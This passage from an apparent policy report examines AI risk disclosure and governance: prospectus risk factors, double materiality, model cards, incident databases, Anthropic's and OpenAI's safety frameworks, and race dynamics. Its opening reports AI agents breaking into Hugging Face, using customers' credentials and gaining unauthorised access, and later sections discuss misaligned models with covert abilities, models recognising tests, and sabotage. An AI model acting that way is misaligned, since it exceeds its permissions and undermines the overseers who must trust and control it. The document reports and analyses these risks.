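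According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The July investigation shows how much independent investigation depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI set the dates and the questions, which did not cover how well its safeguards had worked, and it could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the removals did not hide anything important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced how they drafted their account. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. A court would want to see those instructions before deciding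 whether the company had been careful.

A workable reporting duty would probably cover a short list of events that leave a record, such as an agent reaching the internet from a test that forbids it, or gaining administrator rights that nobody gave it. Staff could check logs for these events without first agreeing on how close the world had come to a catastrophe. A state could follow aviation's example and waive penalties for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims free to claim compensation. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report by early June, and Hugging Face could have learned that another company's agents were already using its customers' credentials.

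## What prospectuses, model reports and risk registers count

Reporting rules apply after something has gone wrong, but companies also describe their risks in advance, in prospectuses for investors, documentation for their models and internal registers. Each kind of document has its own test of what belongs in it. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the choice of what to name and measure shapes which harms people deal with and which they put off. They object especially to treating risk as a technical property of a model, because that favours technical fixes over questions of rights and compensation.

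The first claim here is that people overlook harms that their documents leave out, and the second is that they would spend more on preventing those harms if the documents included them. Published documents are reasonable evidence for the first, but evidence for the second is much harder to find.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its risk factors section, which tells investors how they could lose money, runs to 69,800 words, or about 30% of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). The section fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in the prospectus of SpaceX, a rival in AI (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

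The risks in Anthropic's SEC filing range from losing key staff to human extinction. The company tells investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It also says its most capable models have already shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's models do a growing share of its safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work.

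Anthropic presents each of these harms as a risk to its business. For example, if its models improve too fast for it to add adequate safety measures, the consequences listed in the filing are more safety incidents, intervention by regulators and damage to its reputation. A disaster caused by another company's model is also included, because the public might turn against the whole industry.

Anthropic also warns that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any one insurer, or "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. For investors the risk is bankruptcy, but people hurt in such an incident might also go uncompensated for much of their loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not fully cover the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which was far smaller than the losses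 from a catastrophe would be.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, only requires companies to describe the material factors that make an investment risky. In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. In 1988 it added that the importance of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

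Under that test, as in a judgment-proof company's risk register, a disaster's size stops mattering once it is large enough to destroy the company. Before the filing, the commentary site The State of AI pointed out that these rules are based on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, and predicted that Anthropic would describe catastrophic risk in other terms.

The length of the section is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes the risks. Investors can sue over a material omission from a prospectus, and the company can be liable even if it was careful, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The main passage does begin "Concerns have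 been raised", which leaves open whether the company's leaders share them.

Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against a simple version of the argument that lists of company losses hide harm to society. Although it is restricted to investors' losses, it includes the largest societal risk, an AI catastrophe. But Chakravorti found that it mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention loss of skills. An AI catastrophe would probably ruin Anthropic, while a gradual loss of skill among its customers' staff might never cost it anything. Whether the prospectus includes a harm therefore seems to depend more on how much of the cost the company would bear than on the size of the harm.

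### A second document for everyone else

Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else. With the charity Oxfam, Chakravorti compiled a Register of AI Risks & Remedies, whose 103 entries come from investigations, court cases, news stories and technical reports. The Register ranks risks by severity and records who was harmed and whether a remedy is ready. Comparing the Register with Anthropic's prospectus would show what the new statement should cover. Chakravorti gives three examples of people the prospectus omits: someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor who lost skills, and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text.

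The statement would have to cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Investors might want to know this too, because a customer's gains from AI look larger if nobody counts the cost of checking.

Such a statement could build on a legal duty Anthropic already has. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct" (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Delaware law requires these companies to report on how they have served those interests at least every two years. But they only have to send the report to shareholders, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures so far describe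 its efforts instead of its results.

Anthropic could fairly reply that these three harms are not its own, since none involved its products. The Dutch algorithm belonged to the tax authority, the Polish clinics used a tool for spotting growths in the bowel, and the Kenyan workers labelled text for OpenAI. A Public Risk Statement that covered the whole industry's harms would make no company responsible for any of them, but one that covered only harms proven to come from a single company's models would leave out most diffuse harm.

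A register of past events also can't include a catastrophe that has not happened, but lawyers can describe one in a prospectus.

Chakravorti also argues that harm to outsiders may eventually cost shareholders money. If that is likely, existing rules may already require the company to disclose the harm, and a second document would add little. The case for a second document is stronger for harms that will never cost investors anything, but it rests on the public's interests rather than investors'.

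A voluntary statement would probably be cautious. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", so its lawyers would want to remove anything specific. A law requiring every large developer to answer the same questions would reduce this problem, since a company that answered frankly would no longer stand out.

### Financial and double materiality

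Accountants call the investors' test financial materiality. Under double materiality, a company also has to report its important effects on people and the environment, even if they never affect its profits. The EU adopted this second test in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022.

The European standards require companies to judge harm to others by its severity, meaning how grave it is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. For harm that has not happened yet, companies must also consider how likely it is, but severity takes precedence over likelihood when the possible harm concerns human rights.

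If a chatbot keeps people talking and makes some of them dependent on it, its developer might report nothing under financial materiality until lawsuits or new rules threatened its revenue. Under double materiality, the developer would have to report the dependence if enough users were affected badly enough, however profitable the chatbot was.

The directive would originally have covered about 50,000 companies, including most with more than 250 employees. In December 2025, EU legislators agreed amendments that restrict it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million of turnover, which excludes over four-fifths of those 50,000 companies. The amendments also drop plans for separate industry standards, one of which might have included specific questions about AI for technology companies. They keep double materiality, but a European developer with 900 employees will not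 have to report, however many people use its models.

Large American AI developers may still have to report under the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive. It covers a group based outside the EU if the group has more than €450 million of EU turnover and a large enough European subsidiary or branch, starting with a report on 2028. These groups must report mainly on their effects on others, not on risks to themselves. A covered developer would have to publish something close to Chakravorti's Public Risk Statement in 2029, although the general reporting standards contain no section on AI.

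Companies make the first judgment about which of their effects are material, and auditors give only limited assurance on the result. A developer could decide in good faith that its effect on public trust was too uncertain to report. Under double materiality, a company can't leave out a harm just because the harm costs it nothing, but harms that nobody has measured may still go unreported.

### Whether impact assessments feed risk assessments

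ISO/IEC 42001 separates a company's risk assessment from its impact assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 explains when to carry out an impact assessment, who should be responsible, which foreseeable misuses to consider and how to document the results. It is guidance, so companies can't be certified for following it.

On paper, the impact assessment feeds into the risk assessment, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to consider its results when they assess risk. The standard also requires them to analyse consequences for themselves, individuals and societies.

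Each company sets its own criteria for deciding which risks to treat, and those criteria determine whether an impact assessment's results change anything. Suppose a company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for consequences, multiplies the two, and acts on any risk that scores 10 or more. Its chatbot is almost certain to make some users dependent, so the likelihood score is 5. If the company measures consequences by its own losses, which would be small, the consequence score is 1 and the product is 5, so it doesn't have to act. If it uses the impact assessment's score for the effect on users, say 4, the product is 20 and it has to act.

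The company's legal liability is identical in both cases, so the difference in its response would come from classification alone. An external auditor might not object to the first version, because a note that managers had considered the impact assessment and decided against treatment could satisfy the requirement. The scoring criteria, and an example of a risk that the company treated only because of its effect on others, would be better evidence of whether the assessments were connected.

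Lists of hazards can also omit harms before any scoring begins. Leone de Castris offers a taxonomy that combines the organisational and societal views. Its technical half links sources of risk, such as data and algorithms, to hazards such as leaked information and discriminatory outputs. Damage to health, property or infrastructure appears only in the other half, which covers a system's interaction with its surroundings, so engineers who read only the technical half would find nothing about physical injury. Neither half includes lost skills or lost jobs.

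### What developers write about their models

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and its limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. They used a language model to extract the risks that developers mentioned, then removed duplicates by software and by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks.

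Only 14% of the cards had a section on risk, down from 17% in 2022, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information. Nearly 53,000 cards still had the template's unedited placeholder text where details of the risks should go. Including a heading for risks in the template wasn't enough to make developers think about them.

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers did mention with two other sources. One was a collection of 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, which they treated as researchers' views. The other was the AI Incident Database, which compiles news reports of harm and had 869 incidents in January 2025. Each column shows how one source's entries divide between types of harm:

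| Type of harm | Developers (%) | Researchers (%) | Recorded incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failure | 81 | About 40 | 51 |
| Fraud, manipulation and other malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | Under 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1 | 7 | 2 |

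The developers' priorities match the recorded incidents better than one might expect. The types of harm they mention most account for just over half of the incidents. The harms in the last three rows, which researchers stress far more than developers do, account for only 14%, and privacy and security make up more than half of that. Someone who trusted the database could conclude that developers worry about real problems while researchers worry about speculative ones.

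Developers and researchers both give too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which together make up 35% of incidents but only 14% of developers' entries and 23% of researchers'. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which developers find especially hard to account for. When developers mention these harms, their descriptions are often too vague to be useful. One card lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", a capability that could help someone improve a film or fake a kidnapping.

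The comparison doesn't directly test the division between organisational and societal risk, because bias and toxic content, the harms developers mention most, are harms to other people. Hugging Face also hosts mostly small projects and modified versions of other people's models, so the cards are weak evidence of how a large company runs its risk register. The catalogue does show that slow, broad harms can be almost absent even from documents that aren't written for investors. Developers may simply write about what they can test, such as whether a model fails on texts longer than 128 tokens (the units of text that models process).

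### What incident databases cannot record

The agreement between developers and the database is also of limited reassurance, because both give more weight to harms that happen at a definite time and have a visible cause. Rao and colleagues note that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so journalists are less likely to report them. They regard researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking.

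The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that rates each incident in the database on 13 types of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that rating single incidents cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. Reporting is also voluntary, so the sample is uneven. Several people will report a deepfake of a politician, but when a clinic's doctors become slightly worse at finding growths, there is no event to report.

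Percentages of incidents also do not reflect the scale of each incident. The 4% in the economic, social and environmental row amount to about 35 entries, and an entry describing a change that affected a million workers would count the same as one person's complaint about an image search. The percentages also leave out near misses inside companies, unless somebody discloses them, and catastrophes that have never happened.

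Lawsuit records have a similar bias. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Insurers who use such data to set prices, and companies that use it to fill in their risk registers, will learn most about harms with an identifiable victim and a company worth suing.

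A low share in the database is therefore weak evidence that a slow harm is rare, and it doesn't show that the harm is common either. To find out how common it is, researchers would have to look for it directly, as the health study of people who had drunk DuPont's chemical did.

### What corporate safety research studies

Companies' choices about what to research also affect what they notice. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They identified 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability.

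Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' work had increasingly concentrated on the period before release, especially on testing models and making them follow their developers' intentions. Attention to problems that show up in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, false statements by models, and copyright.

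The pattern follows the stage of a model's life more closely than it follows who bears the loss. Some of these gaps fit the idea that companies neglect harm to others. Addictive features, for example, may increase revenue. But the research also neglected copyright and false statements, even though developers were already facing lawsuits over both. And work on controlling models before release is partly aimed at catastrophic harm, most of which would fall on outsiders.

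Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies study, because a company may investigate addictive features or copyright in detail and keep the findings private on its lawyers' advice. Outsiders can't easily do this research themselves, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues therefore recommend giving external researchers access to that data.

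### Evidence that categories move budgets

The best test so far of whether reporting a harm in a different document changes behaviour comes from mining. Since 2010, American law has required mine owners that report to the SEC to include their mines' safety violations in their financial reports. The government already published these records online, so the law revealed nothing new. In a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these companies' mines with other mines. After the law changed, safety citations at the companies' mines fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, relative to the others. Productivity also fell slightly, which suggests that the improvement cost the owners money.

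This supports the idea that classification has an effect of its own, since the facts and the safety rules were the same for both groups. However, the new reports also made the records more visible to investors, who may have put pressure on managers. If they did, the cost share rose as well. Mining injuries are also easy to count and happen to a company's own workers, so including a harm such as public distrust of information in a financial report might have much less effect.

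An experiment could isolate the label's effect more cleanly. Researchers could ask risk managers to divide an imaginary safety budget among ten risks. One risk would be identical for everyone, with the same harm to outsiders and the same expected cost to the company, but half the managers would see it listed under "risks to the organisation" and half under "risks to society". If the label had a modest effect, of about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly 175 managers in each group would usually be enough to detect it. A weakness of this design is that the managers would not be spending real money.

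Developers' own records would be better evidence. An auditor could look for harms that a company had moved from its societal list to its main register, and compare the staff time and computing devoted to each harm, and the speed of repair, before and after the move. This would isolate the effect of the move only if the company's expected fines and lawsuits stayed the same. That may be rare, because companies often move a harm only after a scandal, when the expected fines and lawsuits have risen too.

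Another test is possible because Europe has narrowed its reporting rules. Many listed companies with 500 to 1,000 employees began reporting under double materiality for 2024, but the amendments exempt them. If their spending on affected communities and consumers now falls relative to that of slightly larger companies that must still report, the duty to report effects on people outside the company was probably influencing spending. Few AI developers are in either set of companies, so the result would apply to them only by analogy.

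## Dividing safety measures between one company and the whole industry

A company can divide its safety measures, as well as its risks, into those it will take on its own and those it thinks every developer should take. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows to manage catastrophic risk. The harm a measure is meant to prevent is the same in either group, but Anthropic has promised to carry out only the measures in the first.

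### A column for Anthropic and a column for everyone

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, set out the safeguards that each level required, and committed Anthropic to stop training and releasing models if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition to include a public commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels" before Version 3.0 removed it.

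The latest edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. It has one column for the company's plans and another for what all leading developers would need to do:

| What an AI system could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, such as filters and access controls | Make a strong argument that misuse or theft of the model won't make individuals or small teams much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
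| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, which probably takes security near RAND Level 4 |
| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it | Report on the system's abilities, its behaviour and how staff monitor it | Make a strong argument that the system won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
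| Double the pace of AI progress | Research unconventional security, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that no user, thief, employee or AI system is likely to cause a catastrophe, even with a powerful state's help |

RAND Level 4 is a security standard from the research organisation RAND, meant to protect a model from state-backed thieves. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but makes no such forecast for new weapons or for AI that speeds up AI research.

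The old policy would have required Anthropic itself to reach Level 4. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research group GovAI, point out that Level 4 is now only a recommendation, though Anthropic has not weakened any protection it already had. In this case, moving a measure from one list to another changed what the company had promised to do.

However, the old promise had an exception in a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

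Anthropic makes three promises that depend on competitors. If it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the last threshold in the table, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If every rival with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay.

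None of these promises covers a close race with one careless rival. A pause would set Anthropic back the most in that situation, and outsiders might also most want somebody to stop then. In April, Anthropic made explicit that it may pause in other cases too, but it did not commit to doing so.

### Reports and goals in place of a promise

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge a significant risk even if its own models add little to the risk from rivals' models. Like a separate list of societal risks, the reports can therefore describe the whole of a danger, including the part that the company has not promised to prevent. If Anthropic relies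 heavily on the argument that its models add little risk, its board and a separate group of trustees must approve the report.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It also lists weaknesses in the case, such as the possibility that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

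The other addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, non-binding goals. One goal was to find ways round the company's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, which illustrates Williams and Freund's complaint that the company is grading its own homework. An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that meets the last threshold and omits information readers would need to assess the risk, or if the trustees ask for a review. A review requested by the trustees need not be public.

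Anthropic also hoped to remove a bad incentive. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. On 10 November it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress, a judgement based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no other announcement.

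The decision was close. METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had read the unredacted August report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is what one would expect from a company if candour had become easier. The declaration also requires less of the company than it once would have. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and it had to do so at a lower threshold for automated research. It now promises to follow the plan in its own column.

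### Whether a lone pause makes things worse

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also cited slow government action, ambiguous results from tests of dangerous capabilities, and RAND's conclusion that its own highest level of security was not yet possible.

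Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one developer pauses and the others' risks stay the same. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the other four developers' chances to more than about 1.25% each.

If the company that stops is much safer than the rest, with a 0.2% chance against their 1.2%, the others need to become only about 4% riskier. The argument is therefore stronger for an unusually careful developer than for a typical one. But every developer can claim to be unusually careful, and outsiders have little evidence to check this.

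A pause could also make other developers safer, by relieving the pressure on them or by alarming governments. Williams and Freund say a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted action to solve the collective problem. They do not expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which have adopted similar frameworks, will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

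Their initial reaction to the new policy was "rather negative", but they still came round to it. They agree that the collective problem is real, and think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. They think this partly because they believe Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway.

Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented these steps as voluntary.

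Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had dipped below their sale price the week before and may have risen for other reasons, but investors do not seem to have punished the company. A six-week delay is a much smaller step than stopping until rivals agree to do the same, and the episode does not show what stopping would cost.

### OpenAI's conditions and its list of tracked risks

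In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, to allow the company to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

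These conditions are reasonable for one company but work less well if every company adopts them. Suppose each of the five developers in the example relaxes its safeguards enough to raise its own risk from 1% to 1.5%. Each could say that half a percentage point was not a meaningful increase, yet the total risk would rise from 4.9% to 7.3%. If other companies copied Anthropic's duty to publish the absolute risk, this rise would at least be visible.

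In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks. The first version, in 2023, had covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new one tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence campaigns. A worrying score on a persuasion test would no longer block a release under the framework.

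The new entry criteria help explain the change. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A chatbot that nudged millions of people's political opinions over several years would have difficulty meeting the criteria for measurability and speed, however much harm it did in total. A short list may be sensible for a company's strictest procedure, but these criteria exclude much latent and diffuse harm before anyone has estimated its size. That harm is left to policies that do not make a release depend on a test result.

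### Two rivals who would share the ruin

Industry-wide rules can be justified even if no developer is reckless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race between two states to launch artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all the mental work that people do. The same algebra applies to two companies.

Launching costs *I*, and the system is worth *V* to whoever launches first. It is safe with probability *π*. If it is not safe, both players suffer a ruinous loss, *D*. In the simplest version the winner takes everything, so the two can expect:

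- **Winner:** *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- **Loser:** −(1 − *π*)*D*

A player who believes the rival is about to launch will launch first if winning is better than losing. The loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and the player launches as soon as *πV* exceeds *I*. The size of the disaster makes no difference. With invented figures of $10 billion for the launch and a 90% chance that the system is safe, the thresholds are:

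| Rule for launching | Value needed if ruin costs each player $1 trillion | Value needed if ruin costs each player $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Launch before the rival does: *I*/*π* | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Launch if the player expects to gain: (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* | $122 billion | $1,122 billion |
| Launch if the two players together expect to gain: (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π* | $233 billion | $2,233 billion |

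Even a player who felt no pressure from its rival and fully counted its own loss from a disaster would launch too early, once the system was worth $122 billion, because the disaster would cost the two players 2*D* and each counts only its own *D*. Tan's calculation also leaves out everyone outside the race. If they stood to lose another $10 trillion, the system would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to justify the launch.

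Under pressure, a player would launch a system worth $11 billion even though it expected to lose about $100 billion, because it would expect to lose as much by waiting. A more accurate risk register would not help, since the company could record *D* perfectly and still launch, believing that holding back would not avoid the risk.

The weak point is the assumption that the rival will launch at once if the player does not. If both could wait, neither would choose to lose $100 billion. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. Mutual restraint can then be stable, provided that the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of going first. In practice, restraint depends on how certain each developer is that the others won't stop, which inspections or a credible public pause could change.

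A developer that believes its system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to launch first. Suppose one player thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 89% chance. Launching first then appears to save 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, which covers the whole cost of the launch. The player would launch even a system worth nothing, and if both players thought this way, both would hurry. Tan attributes this reasoning to the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes the strategy as setting an example that rivals feel pressure to follow, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

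Tan considers two remedies. One is to require the player who launches to post collateral, which it would forfeit if it launched without an independent safety certificate. Closing the gap completely would take collateral of 2*D*, or $2 trillion, which nobody could post, but $100 billion would double the launch threshold to $22 billion. The other is to share the prize. If the loser were guaranteed about 48% of the system's value, the players would wait to launch until the system was worth $233 billion.

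### Who experts think should act

Experts mostly assign responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments, while expecting other people to suffer the most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could change their minds.

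On a scale of 1 to 5, the experts typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and affected members of the public at 4 or 5, but the affected public's responsibility for dealing with the risks at only 2 or 3. They rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5. Developers scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability, which reflected their organisational risk from lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation.

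Experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical, cost-effective measures, five risks stayed above 10%:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with practical measures |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
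| Concentration of power | 11% |

All 24 risks stayed above 5%. The risk from competition between developers fell from about 17% to 7%, one of the largest improvements, which suggests the experts think rules could slow the race.

These are averages of people's opinions, and the bar for a catastrophe was fairly low. More than a million deaths counted, but so did more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more damage than that. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the practical measures, so the experts may have imagined different ones. The order of the risks is probably more informative than the percentages.

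Neither Anthropic's table nor OpenAI's tracked categories include a separate threshold for environmental harm, inequality or concentration of power, although Anthropic mentions the global balance of power when explaining its concern about automated research. Even if every developer followed Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations, much of what worried these experts would remain.

### Rules for every developer at once

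A law could require all developers to take the same precautions, much as capital surcharges apply to every large bank. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. Under Amodei's proposal, states could go further than federal law, and companies that complied could still be sued, whereas SB 3444 in Illinois would have protected them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that states should be able to go further, that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety.

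The proposed speed limit gives a rough measure of how much more a company will accept if its rivals must do the same. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In one case Häggström considers, AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of models. The waits would then add 84 days in total, while the proposed law would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

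American law would not directly bind developers in China. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower progress and for coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls on chips. Tan warns that inspecting rivals would calm a race only while everyone was far from winning. A player that saw its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system, so Tan would combine inspections with a share of the prize for the loser.

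Developers might prefer to agree on a slowdown among themselves, but antitrust law makes that legally risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay new models would withhold products from customers and might keep prices high.

Safety is a poor defence for an agreement that restricts competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 because companies cannot justify such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

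Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate on technology. In 1969 the American government settled a case accusing the largest domestic carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. A broad antitrust exemption for cooperation on AI safety could protect similar agreements to do less.

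A developer can still legally slow down on its own, as Anthropic has, and others can independently follow. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Sharing warnings about security flaws is usually legally safe too, because it does not limit what anyone sells.

Offering to delay if a rival does the same is legally riskier than delaying alone. Anthropic's promises about competitors come close to such an offer, though they mostly commit it to matching better safeguards, which looks more like competition than collusion. Leaders of rival companies joined Amodei's call for a slowdown (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, September 2026). Similar speeches do not prove an agreement, but lawyers could use them as evidence of one.

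Congress could make a narrow exception to antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment for the pandemic. An AI version could cover shared safety tests and the length of delays, but exclude prices, wages and customers. Officials could attend the meetings. A law that set the same waiting period for every developer would not need an exception, because companies that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with one another.
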